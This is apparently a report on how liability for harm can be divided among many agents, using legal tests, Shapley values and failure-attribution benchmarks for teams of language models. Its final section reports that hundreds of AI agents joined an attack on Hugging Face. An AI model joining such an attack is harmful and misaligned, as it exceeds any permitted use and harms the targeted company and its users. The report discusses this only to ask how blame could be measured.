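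Shapley shares satisfy the principle because they add up to the extra harm when the baseline is due care. The NESS test satisfies it too. If the agents switch to due care one at a time, only the losses that due care can't prevent remain at the end, so every other loss disappears at some step. The agent who switches at that step was necessary for the loss, given the agents who were still careless, and is therefore a NESS cause. Every avoidable loss thus has at least one NESS cause from whom the victim can recover it.

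The two approaches can still hold different people liable. In the earlier case, a doctor prescribes a fatal drug and a careless nurse fails to give it, so the patient survives in worse health. If death is a loss of 10 and the worse health is a loss of 1, the doctor's Shapley value is (10 + 0)/2 = 5 and the nurse's is (1 − 9)/2 = −4. Because the nurse can't owe a negative amount and the total loss is 1, the doctor pays 1 and the nurse pays nothing. Under the NESS test, the nurse pays for the whole loss, because the patient's health would have worsened without treatment whatever the doctor had prescribed.

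Lando and Schweizer prefer the Shapley value, partly because it accounts for harm that one agent prevented. It also allows for degrees of responsibility. At the salmon pond, all three firms are NESS causes, but the firm that poured in 50 units has a Shapley share four times that of either other firm (own calculation).

The principle depends on a court deciding beforehand what each agent should do. In the first lake example, one filter costing 6 was enough to prevent a harm of 10, so efficient care requires one particular factory to buy a filter. If the court names that factory, it alone is at fault for discharging, owes the full 10 and buys the filter. If the court instead blames both factories and each pays 5, the charges still total 10, but neither factory buys a filter for 6. The proof then shows only that the outcome is no worse than buying two filters for 12 (own derivation).

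### Several charges for one river

The principle sets a minimum for the total charge but no maximum. The table compares four charges in the river example, where two polluters together kill 100 fish and one alone kills 70. Each charge applies only to firms that pollute, and a lone polluter always owes 70. If prevention costs each firm 49, both should prevent. If it costs 60, both should pollute, because losing 100 fish is better than spending 120 on prevention. The equilibria assume strict liability and exclude random choices (own calculations).

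| Charge | Each firm owes if both pollute | Total | Equilibria if prevention costs 49 | Equilibria if prevention costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 30 | 60 | both prevent; both pollute | both prevent; both pollute |
| Shapley | 50 | 100 | both prevent | both prevent; both pollute |
| Stand-alone | 70 | 140 | both prevent | both prevent |
| Whole harm | 100 | 200 | both prevent | both prevent |

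When prevention costs 49, every charge above the marginal one removes the bad equilibrium. When it costs 60, the two highest charges also remove the good equilibrium. A negligence rule would avoid this if the court knew the cost of prevention, because polluting would not count as negligent at a cost of 60 and nobody would have to pay.

The NESS test's result here depends on whether the two firms' chemicals interact. If they don't, 30 of the dead fish would have survived without A's pollution, 30 would have survived without B's, and either firm alone would have killed the other 40. Each firm is then a cause of 70 deaths, and if they split the 40, each pays for 50. But if the chemicals combined to kill 100 fish that neither would have harmed alone, each firm is a cause of all 100 deaths. The Shapley share is 50 in both cases (own calculation).

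The stand-alone charge works for two arsonists but not for the three people who push the car. One person pushing alone does no harm, so each person's stand-alone charge is zero, as is their marginal charge. Shapley shares would make each of them pay a third of the car's value.

Average participation, which Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed as a compromise for assigning blame, also stays above zero when harm is overdetermined. In the river example, each firm could have saved 30 fish on its own, and the two together could have saved 100. Averaged over the three possible groups, each firm's part is (30 + 50)/3, or about 27, which is even less than the marginal charge. A lone polluter owes about 47, so if prevention costs 49, each firm pollutes whether or not the other does.

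An authority could double these charges to 53 for each of two polluters, which would deter them. But a lone polluter would then owe 93 for a harm of 70 (own calculations).

In 2007, Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat proposed "total liability for excessive harm" for cases where an authority can measure the total harm but can't tell who caused what. Every participant pays the entire difference between the actual harm and the harm in the efficient outcome. If prevention costs 49, no fish die in the efficient outcome, so each firm owes 100 when both pollute.

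But a firm that prevents its own pollution still owes 70 for the fish that the other firm kills. Prevention therefore lowers its bill by only 30, as under the marginal charge, and it is still an equilibrium for both firms to pollute. However, the firms now prefer the equilibrium in which both prevent, because each loses only 49 there, compared with 100 if both pollute. Under marginal charges, each was better off when both polluted. The firms might now be able to save the fish just by talking to each other (own derivation).

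### Charging the first mover

When agents act in turn, a court can charge each for the harm it adds when it acts. These charges always sum to the total harm. If A pollutes the river first and B follows, A owes 70 and B owes 30. A would rather spend 49 on prevention. B would then owe 70 for polluting, so it would prefer prevention too.

The rule works less well when harm is jointly necessary. Van Velthoven and van Wijck show that it can be inefficient if the first agent is not held responsible for what a later agent will predictably do. Suppose two acts cause a harm of 100 only in combination, and acting is worth 30 to A and 120 to B (own figures). Only B should act, for a net value of 120. But if A can act first without paying, it will, and B will then act too and pay 100, which reduces the net value to 50. If A had to pay the full marginal charge, it would foresee B's act and stay out.

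If agents are charged in order for the harm each adds, the first to cause an overdetermined harm owes for all of it and later ones owe nothing, so each has a reason to wait. If two agents would each gain 60 and the harm is 100, neither will act first, although both acting would produce a net gain of 20. The court also has to know who acted first, which may be impossible when two fires have merged.

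### Charging the group

A court can instead compare the actual harm with the harm that would have occurred if nobody in the group had been careless. In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co.* (1952), two polluters killed the plaintiff's fish, and the court held both liable for the whole loss because it considered the loss indivisible. Lando and Schweizer find that this kind of joint liability gives the right incentives for care, since the polluters together pay for the extra harm.

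They would rather divide liability by how much each polluter emitted, where courts can measure that, because joint liability can be too heavy for someone who contributed little. In their example, two firms emit 15 and 25 against a limit of 10 each, causing extra harm of 1,200. If the firms split this in proportion to their excess emissions of 5 and 15, they would pay 300 and 900 (own calculation). Marginal charges would be 375 and 975.

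Van Velthoven and van Wijck point out that group charges also suit agents who coordinate their actions. Suppose two partners each gain 110 from acting, and together their acts cause a harm of 100 that neither act would cause alone. Both should act, because their combined gains exceed the harm by 120. Under marginal charges, each would owe 100, leaving the pair with 20. They would do better to have only one of them act, which causes no harm and leaves them with 110. If the pair owes exactly 100 for the harm, both act (own figures).

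### Adding hypothetical partners

Difference rewards give a rover no reason to go first to a target that needs two observers. D++, which Aida Rahmattalabi and colleagues introduced in 2016, adds hypothetical partners to the calculation. The designer imagines k extra copies of the rover at its position and divides the team's gain by k:

D++ = (G with k copies of agent i added − G) / k.

If the target is worth 10, adding one copy of the lone rover raises the team's total from 0 to 10, so the rover earns 10. This reward can attract the rover to the target, where a real partner may join it.

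The reward can also mislead the rover. Suppose another target is worth 4 and needs only one observer. The rover earns 10 for waiting for a partner at the first target and 4 for going to the second, so it will wait even if no partner ever comes, and the team will get nothing (own figures).

Adding copies of an agent does not help when harm is overdetermined, because a third arsonist would change nothing. The house is saved only if both arsonists refrain. The corresponding charge would divide the harm by k + 1, where k is the smallest number of other agents who would have to refrain along with agent i to prevent the harm. Each arsonist would owe half the value of the house, and each of the three people pushing the car would owe half its value. If twenty of the 26 mills were enough to ruin the creek, each mill would owe a seventh of the damage (own adaptation).

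These amounts are the harm multiplied by Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. If n identical agents act and T are enough to cause the harm, the charges total n/(n − T + 1) times the harm. The total is never less than the harm, so under negligence the charge satisfies the compensation principle. But it can be much more than the harm; the mills, for example, would together pay 3.7 times the damage (own derivation).

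### When acting is worth the harm

In the two-agent game with gains of 60 each and a harm of 100, both agents should act. A stand-alone charge makes each pay 100, so neither acts. Equal shares of 50 leave each with a net gain of 10.

This holds for larger groups too. Suppose n agents each gain g from acting, and a harm H occurs if at least one of them acts. All of them acting is better than none acting if

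n × g > H, which means g > H/n.

Under strict liability with equal shares, an agent that expects all the others to act will pay H/n if it joins them. It therefore acts if g > H/n, which is the condition for everyone to act. Apart from ties, no equilibrium has only some of the agents acting, because if k agents gain by acting and paying H/k each, another agent would gain by joining them and paying only H/(k + 1) (own derivation).

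So equal shares prevent everyone from acting if and only if the harm exceeds their total gains, but they don't ensure that everyone acts when the gains are larger. If g lies between H/n and H, nobody acting is also an equilibrium, because a lone actor would pay for the whole harm. In the game with gains of 60, an agent facing equal shares acts only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will. Under marginal charges it would need to be only 40% sure (own calculation), so shares make the good equilibrium harder to reach.

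### Excessive care

Guttel and colleagues call this problem excessive care. In one version of their lake example, either factory's waste alone causes 10 in contamination harm, so preventing it takes two filters. The filters cost 6 each, or 12 in total, which is more than the harm they would prevent. If both factories discharge and split the harm under strict liability, each pays 5, less than the price of a filter, and neither wants one. But if one factory buys a filter anyway, the other would owe the full 10 for discharging, so it buys one too.

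The result is worse if the filters cost 4 and 8. The first factory buys its filter whatever the other does, because 4 is less than the 5 or more it would otherwise owe. The second then prefers paying 8 to owing 10. In the only equilibrium, the factories spend 12 to prevent a harm of 10. Marginal charges would at least allow the efficient outcome, since neither factory would owe anything if both discharged (own calculation).

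Guttel and colleagues argue that no way of dividing liability can prevent excessive care. If the factories split the harm 3 to 7 instead of equally, both discharging would again be an equilibrium, but so would both buying filters (own calculation). A sharing rule applies only when at least two agents are liable. A factory with a filter isn't liable, so if only one factory had a filter, the other would bear the whole harm under any split. The waste can be large when many agents must all take care. If ten factories each needed a filter costing 9, all ten buying filters could be an equilibrium, and together they would spend 90 to prevent a harm of 10 (own figures, from their general condition).

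A negligence rule can also lead to excessive care. Courts often check whether the defendant failed to take a precaution whose benefit would have exceeded its cost, because this is easier than working out the best combination of precautions for everyone. If filters cost 6 each and neither factory has one, buying both isn't worthwhile, so neither factory is negligent. Once one factory has a filter, the other is negligent for not buying one, because a second filter would prevent a harm of 10 for 6. According to Guttel and colleagues, this problem disappears if the court knows the efficient outcome, or if agents can adjust their care in arbitrarily small steps.

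They propose an "excessive-care defence". Under negligence, a factory would owe nothing if it could show that its filter became worthwhile only because the other factory had spent too much. Under strict liability, it would share the harm as if both factories had polluted. If the filters cost 4 and 8, the first factory would then pay 4 for its filter and 5 for the other's pollution, so it would do better not to buy the filter (own calculation). The incentive is right, but a court might find it awkward to charge a factory for contamination it had paid to avoid.

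To discourage agents from taking too little care as well, Guttel and colleagues combine this defence with a rule they call "Efficient Strict Liability". Only the negligent agents share the harm, but if no one was negligent, everyone who caused the harm shares it. Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz had proposed a similar division in 1989, which van Velthoven and van Wijck note requires the court to calculate the efficient levels of care.

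### Agents that can't pay

None of these charges deters an agent that has too little money. If each firm on the river has only 40, it will pollute under all four charges in the table, because prevention costs 49 and a court can collect at most 40 from it.

One agent's insolvency can also change how much care the others take. Under strict liability, Guttel and colleagues expect solvent agents to take more care because they will bear more of the harm. That may be too much care. Suppose B has no money and acts in the game with gains of 60. A would have to pay the full 100 if it joined in, so it stays out. The harm happens anyway, and A's gain of 60 is lost (own example). Under negligence, solvent agents may take less care. If preventing harm requires everyone's precautions, one agent's failure to take them makes the others' precautions less useful, so courts will demand less of the other agents.

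Many American states have moved away from making each wrongdoer liable for the full damages, partly because solvent defendants had to pay for insolvent ones. If each defendant owes only a share, the victim bears the loss when one of them can't pay. English courts faced this problem when several employers had exposed a worker to asbestos and nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the worker's mesothelioma, a type of cancer. In *Barker v. Corus* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk.

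Van Velthoven and van Wijck show that such shares give efficient incentives when the risks add up, because each employer expects to pay for exactly the risk it added. But one of Barker's employers was insolvent, so his widow could not have recovered that employer's share. Parliament overturned the rule the same year and made each responsible employer liable for the full damages in mesothelioma cases. An employer that pays can still seek contributions from any others that are solvent.

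## Can an AI agent's marginal harm be measured?

A court can work out the marginal charge for a camper who left a fire burning just by imagining that the camper had put it out. This is harder with a team of AI agents, which may exchange hundreds of messages before anything goes wrong. But an investigator who still has the agents' programs can run them again, which isn't possible with people.

The calculation needs four things:

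- a record of what each agent did and what it knew at the time
- a baseline action for the agent being charged
- a model of how the other agents would have responded to the baseline action
- a value for the harm, both as it happened and as it would have been

Most of the earlier examples could do without the third item because the agents acted at the same time.

### Would the others have reacted?

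Suppose agent A summarises an invoice for agent B, which pays the company's bills. A leaves out a warning that the invoice may be fake, B pays it, and the company loses 100. A's baseline action is to include the warning. If the calculation holds B's payment fixed, the company loses 100 anyway and A's marginal charge is zero. If the calculation accounts for B's response to the warning, and B would have refused to pay, A's charge is 100. If B refuses to pay after such warnings 80% of the time, A's expected charge is 80 (own figures).

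Difference rewards hold the other agents' actions fixed, which makes sense for agents that act simultaneously. But when agents act in turn, holding those actions fixed would excuse any agent that does harm by misleading another.

An agent's charge can also be lower when the calculation allows for how others would have reacted. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe a bodyguard who can put an antidote in either the water or the wine. The bodyguard chooses the water, an assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the poison had stayed in the wine, the bodyguard could have saved the victim by choosing the wine. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard's choice made no difference. Triantafyllou and colleagues object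 to a leading definition of causation because it counts that choice as a cause of the death.

The baseline should cover everything the agent would have done, not just one act (own derivation). In another of their examples, an assassin poisons a glass of water and would have poisoned it later if it had still been clean. If the calculation replaces only the first poisoning and lets the assassin carry on, the victim dies anyway, and the assassin's backup plan reduces the charge to zero.

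### Replaying one run with the same luck

The 2022 paper models agents with a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, every agent observes part of the situation, updates what it knows and chooses an action. An agent's policy sets the probability of each action based on what the agent knows. The agents' actions and chance then determine the next situation.

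These probabilities don't settle what would have happened in one particular run. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore turn the process into a structural causal model, in which each event is a fixed function of earlier events and a noise term that represents luck. For example,

action of agent i = g(what i knows, i's noise term).

To find out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, researchers can replace that one action, keep every noise term from the actual run, and recompute everything that follows. The other agents keep the same policies but respond to what they would have seen after the replaced action.

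Marginal harm is hard to measure because nobody observes the noise. Suppose B pays half of all suspicious invoices, with or without a warning. A warning may never change B's decision, or it may always reverse it, so that B pays exactly the invoices it would otherwise have refused. We can't tell which is true from data on how often B pays, but A's charge for leaving out the warning is 0 in the first case and 100 in the second (own example). Triantafyllou and colleagues use a class of models that rules out the second case. This assumption seems sensible, but they acknowledge that the choice of model can greatly affect which actions count as causes.

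The method was tested on a card game in which two agents play against two opponents. Each player holds cards numbered 1 to 5. In each round, a prize card is turned up, everyone plays a card, and the team with the higher total wins the prize. In one game, the prizes came up in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and all four players played the card equal to the prize every time, so the game ended 0–0.

Triantafyllou and colleagues looked for the smallest sets of changes that would have let the agents win, and found 19. The first agent could have won the game by opening with a 1 or a 2 instead of a 5. The second agent could also have done so without any change by the first, but only by changing at least two of its plays. Only the first agent can therefore be pivotal if the baseline replaces a single play, while both are if it replaces an agent's whole game. Later actions can't always be held fixed, because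 an agent that opens with its 1 can't play the same card again in the last round (own derivation).

The search takes a lot of computation because it tries the agents' alternative actions one by one. Two agents with five cards each can play them in 14,400 ways. With eight cards each, as in the largest games tested, there are about 1.6 billion ways (own calculations). Triantafyllou and colleagues limited the search to sets of at most four actions, mainly to keep the results easy to interpret. They also assumed they knew every policy and noise term, but investigators of a real accident will seldom know all of these.

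### Comparing probabilities

Mu and Najib avoid the problem of unobserved noise by comparing probabilities over all possible runs. Their model is a concurrent stochastic game, in which all agents act at once in each state and chance helps to determine the next state. An agent's strategy depends only on the current state. Their counterfactual question is how likely the harm would have been if some agents had kept their strategies and the rest had done their best to prevent it:

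v(S) = lowest possible probability of harm when the agents in S keep their strategies.

For the first vehicle at the snowy junction, the degree of responsibility is the average of how much its failure to brake raises the risk of a crash when the other vehicle brakes and when it doesn't:

(0.6 − 0.12)/2 + (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.64.

If both vehicles brake, each has a degree of zero. They still crash 12% of the time, but neither could have lowered the risk. Since the degree depends only on strategies and probabilities, a vehicle that doesn't brake gets the same degree whether or not it crashes. This makes the degree more suitable for a regulator that wants to discourage risky behaviour than for a court that has to divide the cost of one accident.

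Mu and Najib prove that computing a degree takes polynomial space, meaning the memory required grows no faster than some power of the model's size. The time required can grow much faster, because the Shapley formula uses every group of agents. The two values needed for a marginal charge each take only polynomial time to compute. But the model itself can become very large, since ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations of actions in every state (own calculations).

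### Uncertain behaviour and Blackstone consistency

Both methods require knowing the agents' policies, but an investigator may have only a range of plausible policies, such as one estimated from past behaviour. For this case, Triantafyllou and colleagues' 2021 paper on blame proposes a condition called Blackstone consistency, under which no agent receives more blame than it would if the investigator knew everyone's policy. The name refers to the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

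An investigator can satisfy the condition by calculating an agent's blame under every plausible combination of policies and assigning the lowest result. Simpler approaches don't. In the tests, using a single best estimate of the policies typically gave an agent too much Shapley blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Using the plausible policies under which the team performs best keeps the total blame from being too high, but an individual agent may still receive too much.

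The drawback of Blackstone consistency is that less blame is assigned as uncertainty grows. Total Shapley blame fell as the possible error in the policies increased, and marginal blame dropped to zero even when the possible error was small.

In the example of the two arsonists, suppose an investigator knows that A lit a fire but isn't sure whether B did. If B did, A's marginal charge would be zero, though A's Shapley share would still be 50. The lowest plausible marginal charge is therefore zero, however unlikely B's fire is. If there is a 10% chance that B lit a fire, A's expected marginal charge is 90, which would preserve much of the deterrent. But charging A 90 would break the condition whenever B did light a fire (own calculations).

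A shortcut in the tests also made marginal blame lower than necessary. In terms of harm, Triantafyllou and colleagues took the lowest plausible actual harm and subtracted the highest plausible harm without the agent's mistakes, even though the two might come from different policies. To use an example that isn't from the paper, suppose B causes harm of between 20 and 60, and A always adds 10. A's marginal charge is 10 whatever B does, but the shortcut subtracts a hypothetical harm of 60 from an actual harm of 30, so A gets no blame.

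Blackstone consistency could also reward an operator for keeping vague records, since more uncertainty can only lower its agents' blame.

### Tracing failures in teams of language models

Researchers who study teams of language models usually ask the simpler question of which agent made the mistake and when. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built Who&When, a dataset of 184 records of failed tasks from 127 such teams. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the agent and the step responsible for each failure. If an agent had searched the web, they had to visit the same sites to see whether it had missed the information or the information wasn't there. At first, they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

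Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a language model could find the same answers. The model identified the right agent most often when it saw the whole record at once. It was right 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It identified the right step most often when it saw one step at a time, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. The figures for random guessing are averages calculated for this report. In the longest records, which had 93 to 130 steps, the model almost never found the right step.

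The methods were more useful across many failures. In one team, all three correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive mistake. That could help a developer decide which agent to repair, but charging an agent for a particular accident requires the right answer for that accident.

Later results are better but still far from reliable. *DeFA* (2026) applies the step-by-step method to the same records with three language models. They identified the agent in 41% to 47% of cases and the exact step in 22% to 27%, and came within three steps of it in about 60%. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 scores for the same method were 28% to 35% for the agent and 13% to 20% for the step, weighted by the number of records from each kind of team (own calculations). *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) counts 126 records from automatically designed teams and 58 from a hand-built one.

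*DeFA* uses the step-by-step method only for comparison, so methods designed for the task may do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes one such method, which comes closer to computing a marginal charge. It traces how errors spread from agent to agent, shortlists steps, and checks which correction would have changed the outcome. According to *DCFA* (2026), existing methods still do worse on long records.

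A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, relies less on expert judgement. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators took successful runs, inserted an error into each, and kept only those that then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. A method tested on them must not see where the error was inserted, so *BLADE* (2026) removes the data that would reveal it.

### Do the benchmarks include overdetermined failures?

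Who&When Pro seems to exclude by design runs in which several errors were each enough to cause the failure. Each run succeeded before the creators inserted the error, so it contained no other error that was enough to make it fail. *DeFA* notes that some runs have several acceptable answers, but this doesn't mean that more than one error was enough on its own.

The original Who&When may include overdetermined failures, because several agents make mistakes in many of its records. But its label for each failure gives only one agent and one step. Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn failure into success, and they choose the earliest if there are several. They assume that the later steps would be correct once the mistake is corrected. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead chooses the first step after which every possible continuation fails.

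Suppose A makes an error, then B makes another, and no later step can repair the damage. The table compares the two labels with the marginal charges if B would have made its error anyway (own derivation).

| Case | Earliest decisive error | First step after which failure is certain | Marginal charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors are needed for the failure | A's | B's | A and B each owe the whole loss |
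| Either error is enough for the failure | A's | A's | neither owes anything |

When both errors are needed to cause the failure, the two definitions blame different agents, and a marginal charge would bill both. When either error is enough, both definitions blame A, but A would owe nothing under a marginal charge. A method could therefore score 100% on one of these benchmarks and still be a poor guide to what each agent should pay.

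Other datasets record more than one error. *DCFA* mentions TRAIL, which identifies every error in a run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which experts label each failure from several perspectives, because the right answer can be ambiguous. But a complete list of errors doesn't show which of them would have caused the failure alone. To find out, an investigator would have to rerun the task with different combinations of errors corrected.

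### Hundreds of agents at once

METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that July. No one seems to have published an estimate of how much any single agent contributed.

Such an estimate would be hard to make even with perfect records. If the attack would have done as much damage with any one agent missing, every agent's marginal charge is zero. If each agent slightly raised the chance of success, measuring the effect would take a great many reruns. For example, if removing one agent lowered the chance from 50% to 49%, an investigator would have to simulate the attack about 20,000 times with the agent and 20,000 times without it before the difference was likely to reach two standard errors. Calculating an exact Shapley value for one of 700 agents would involve more than 10²¹⁰ groups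 of other agents, unless symmetry reduced the work (own calculations).

Charging the operator for all its agents together would be much easier, because the investigator would need to estimate only the harm that would have occurred without any of them.
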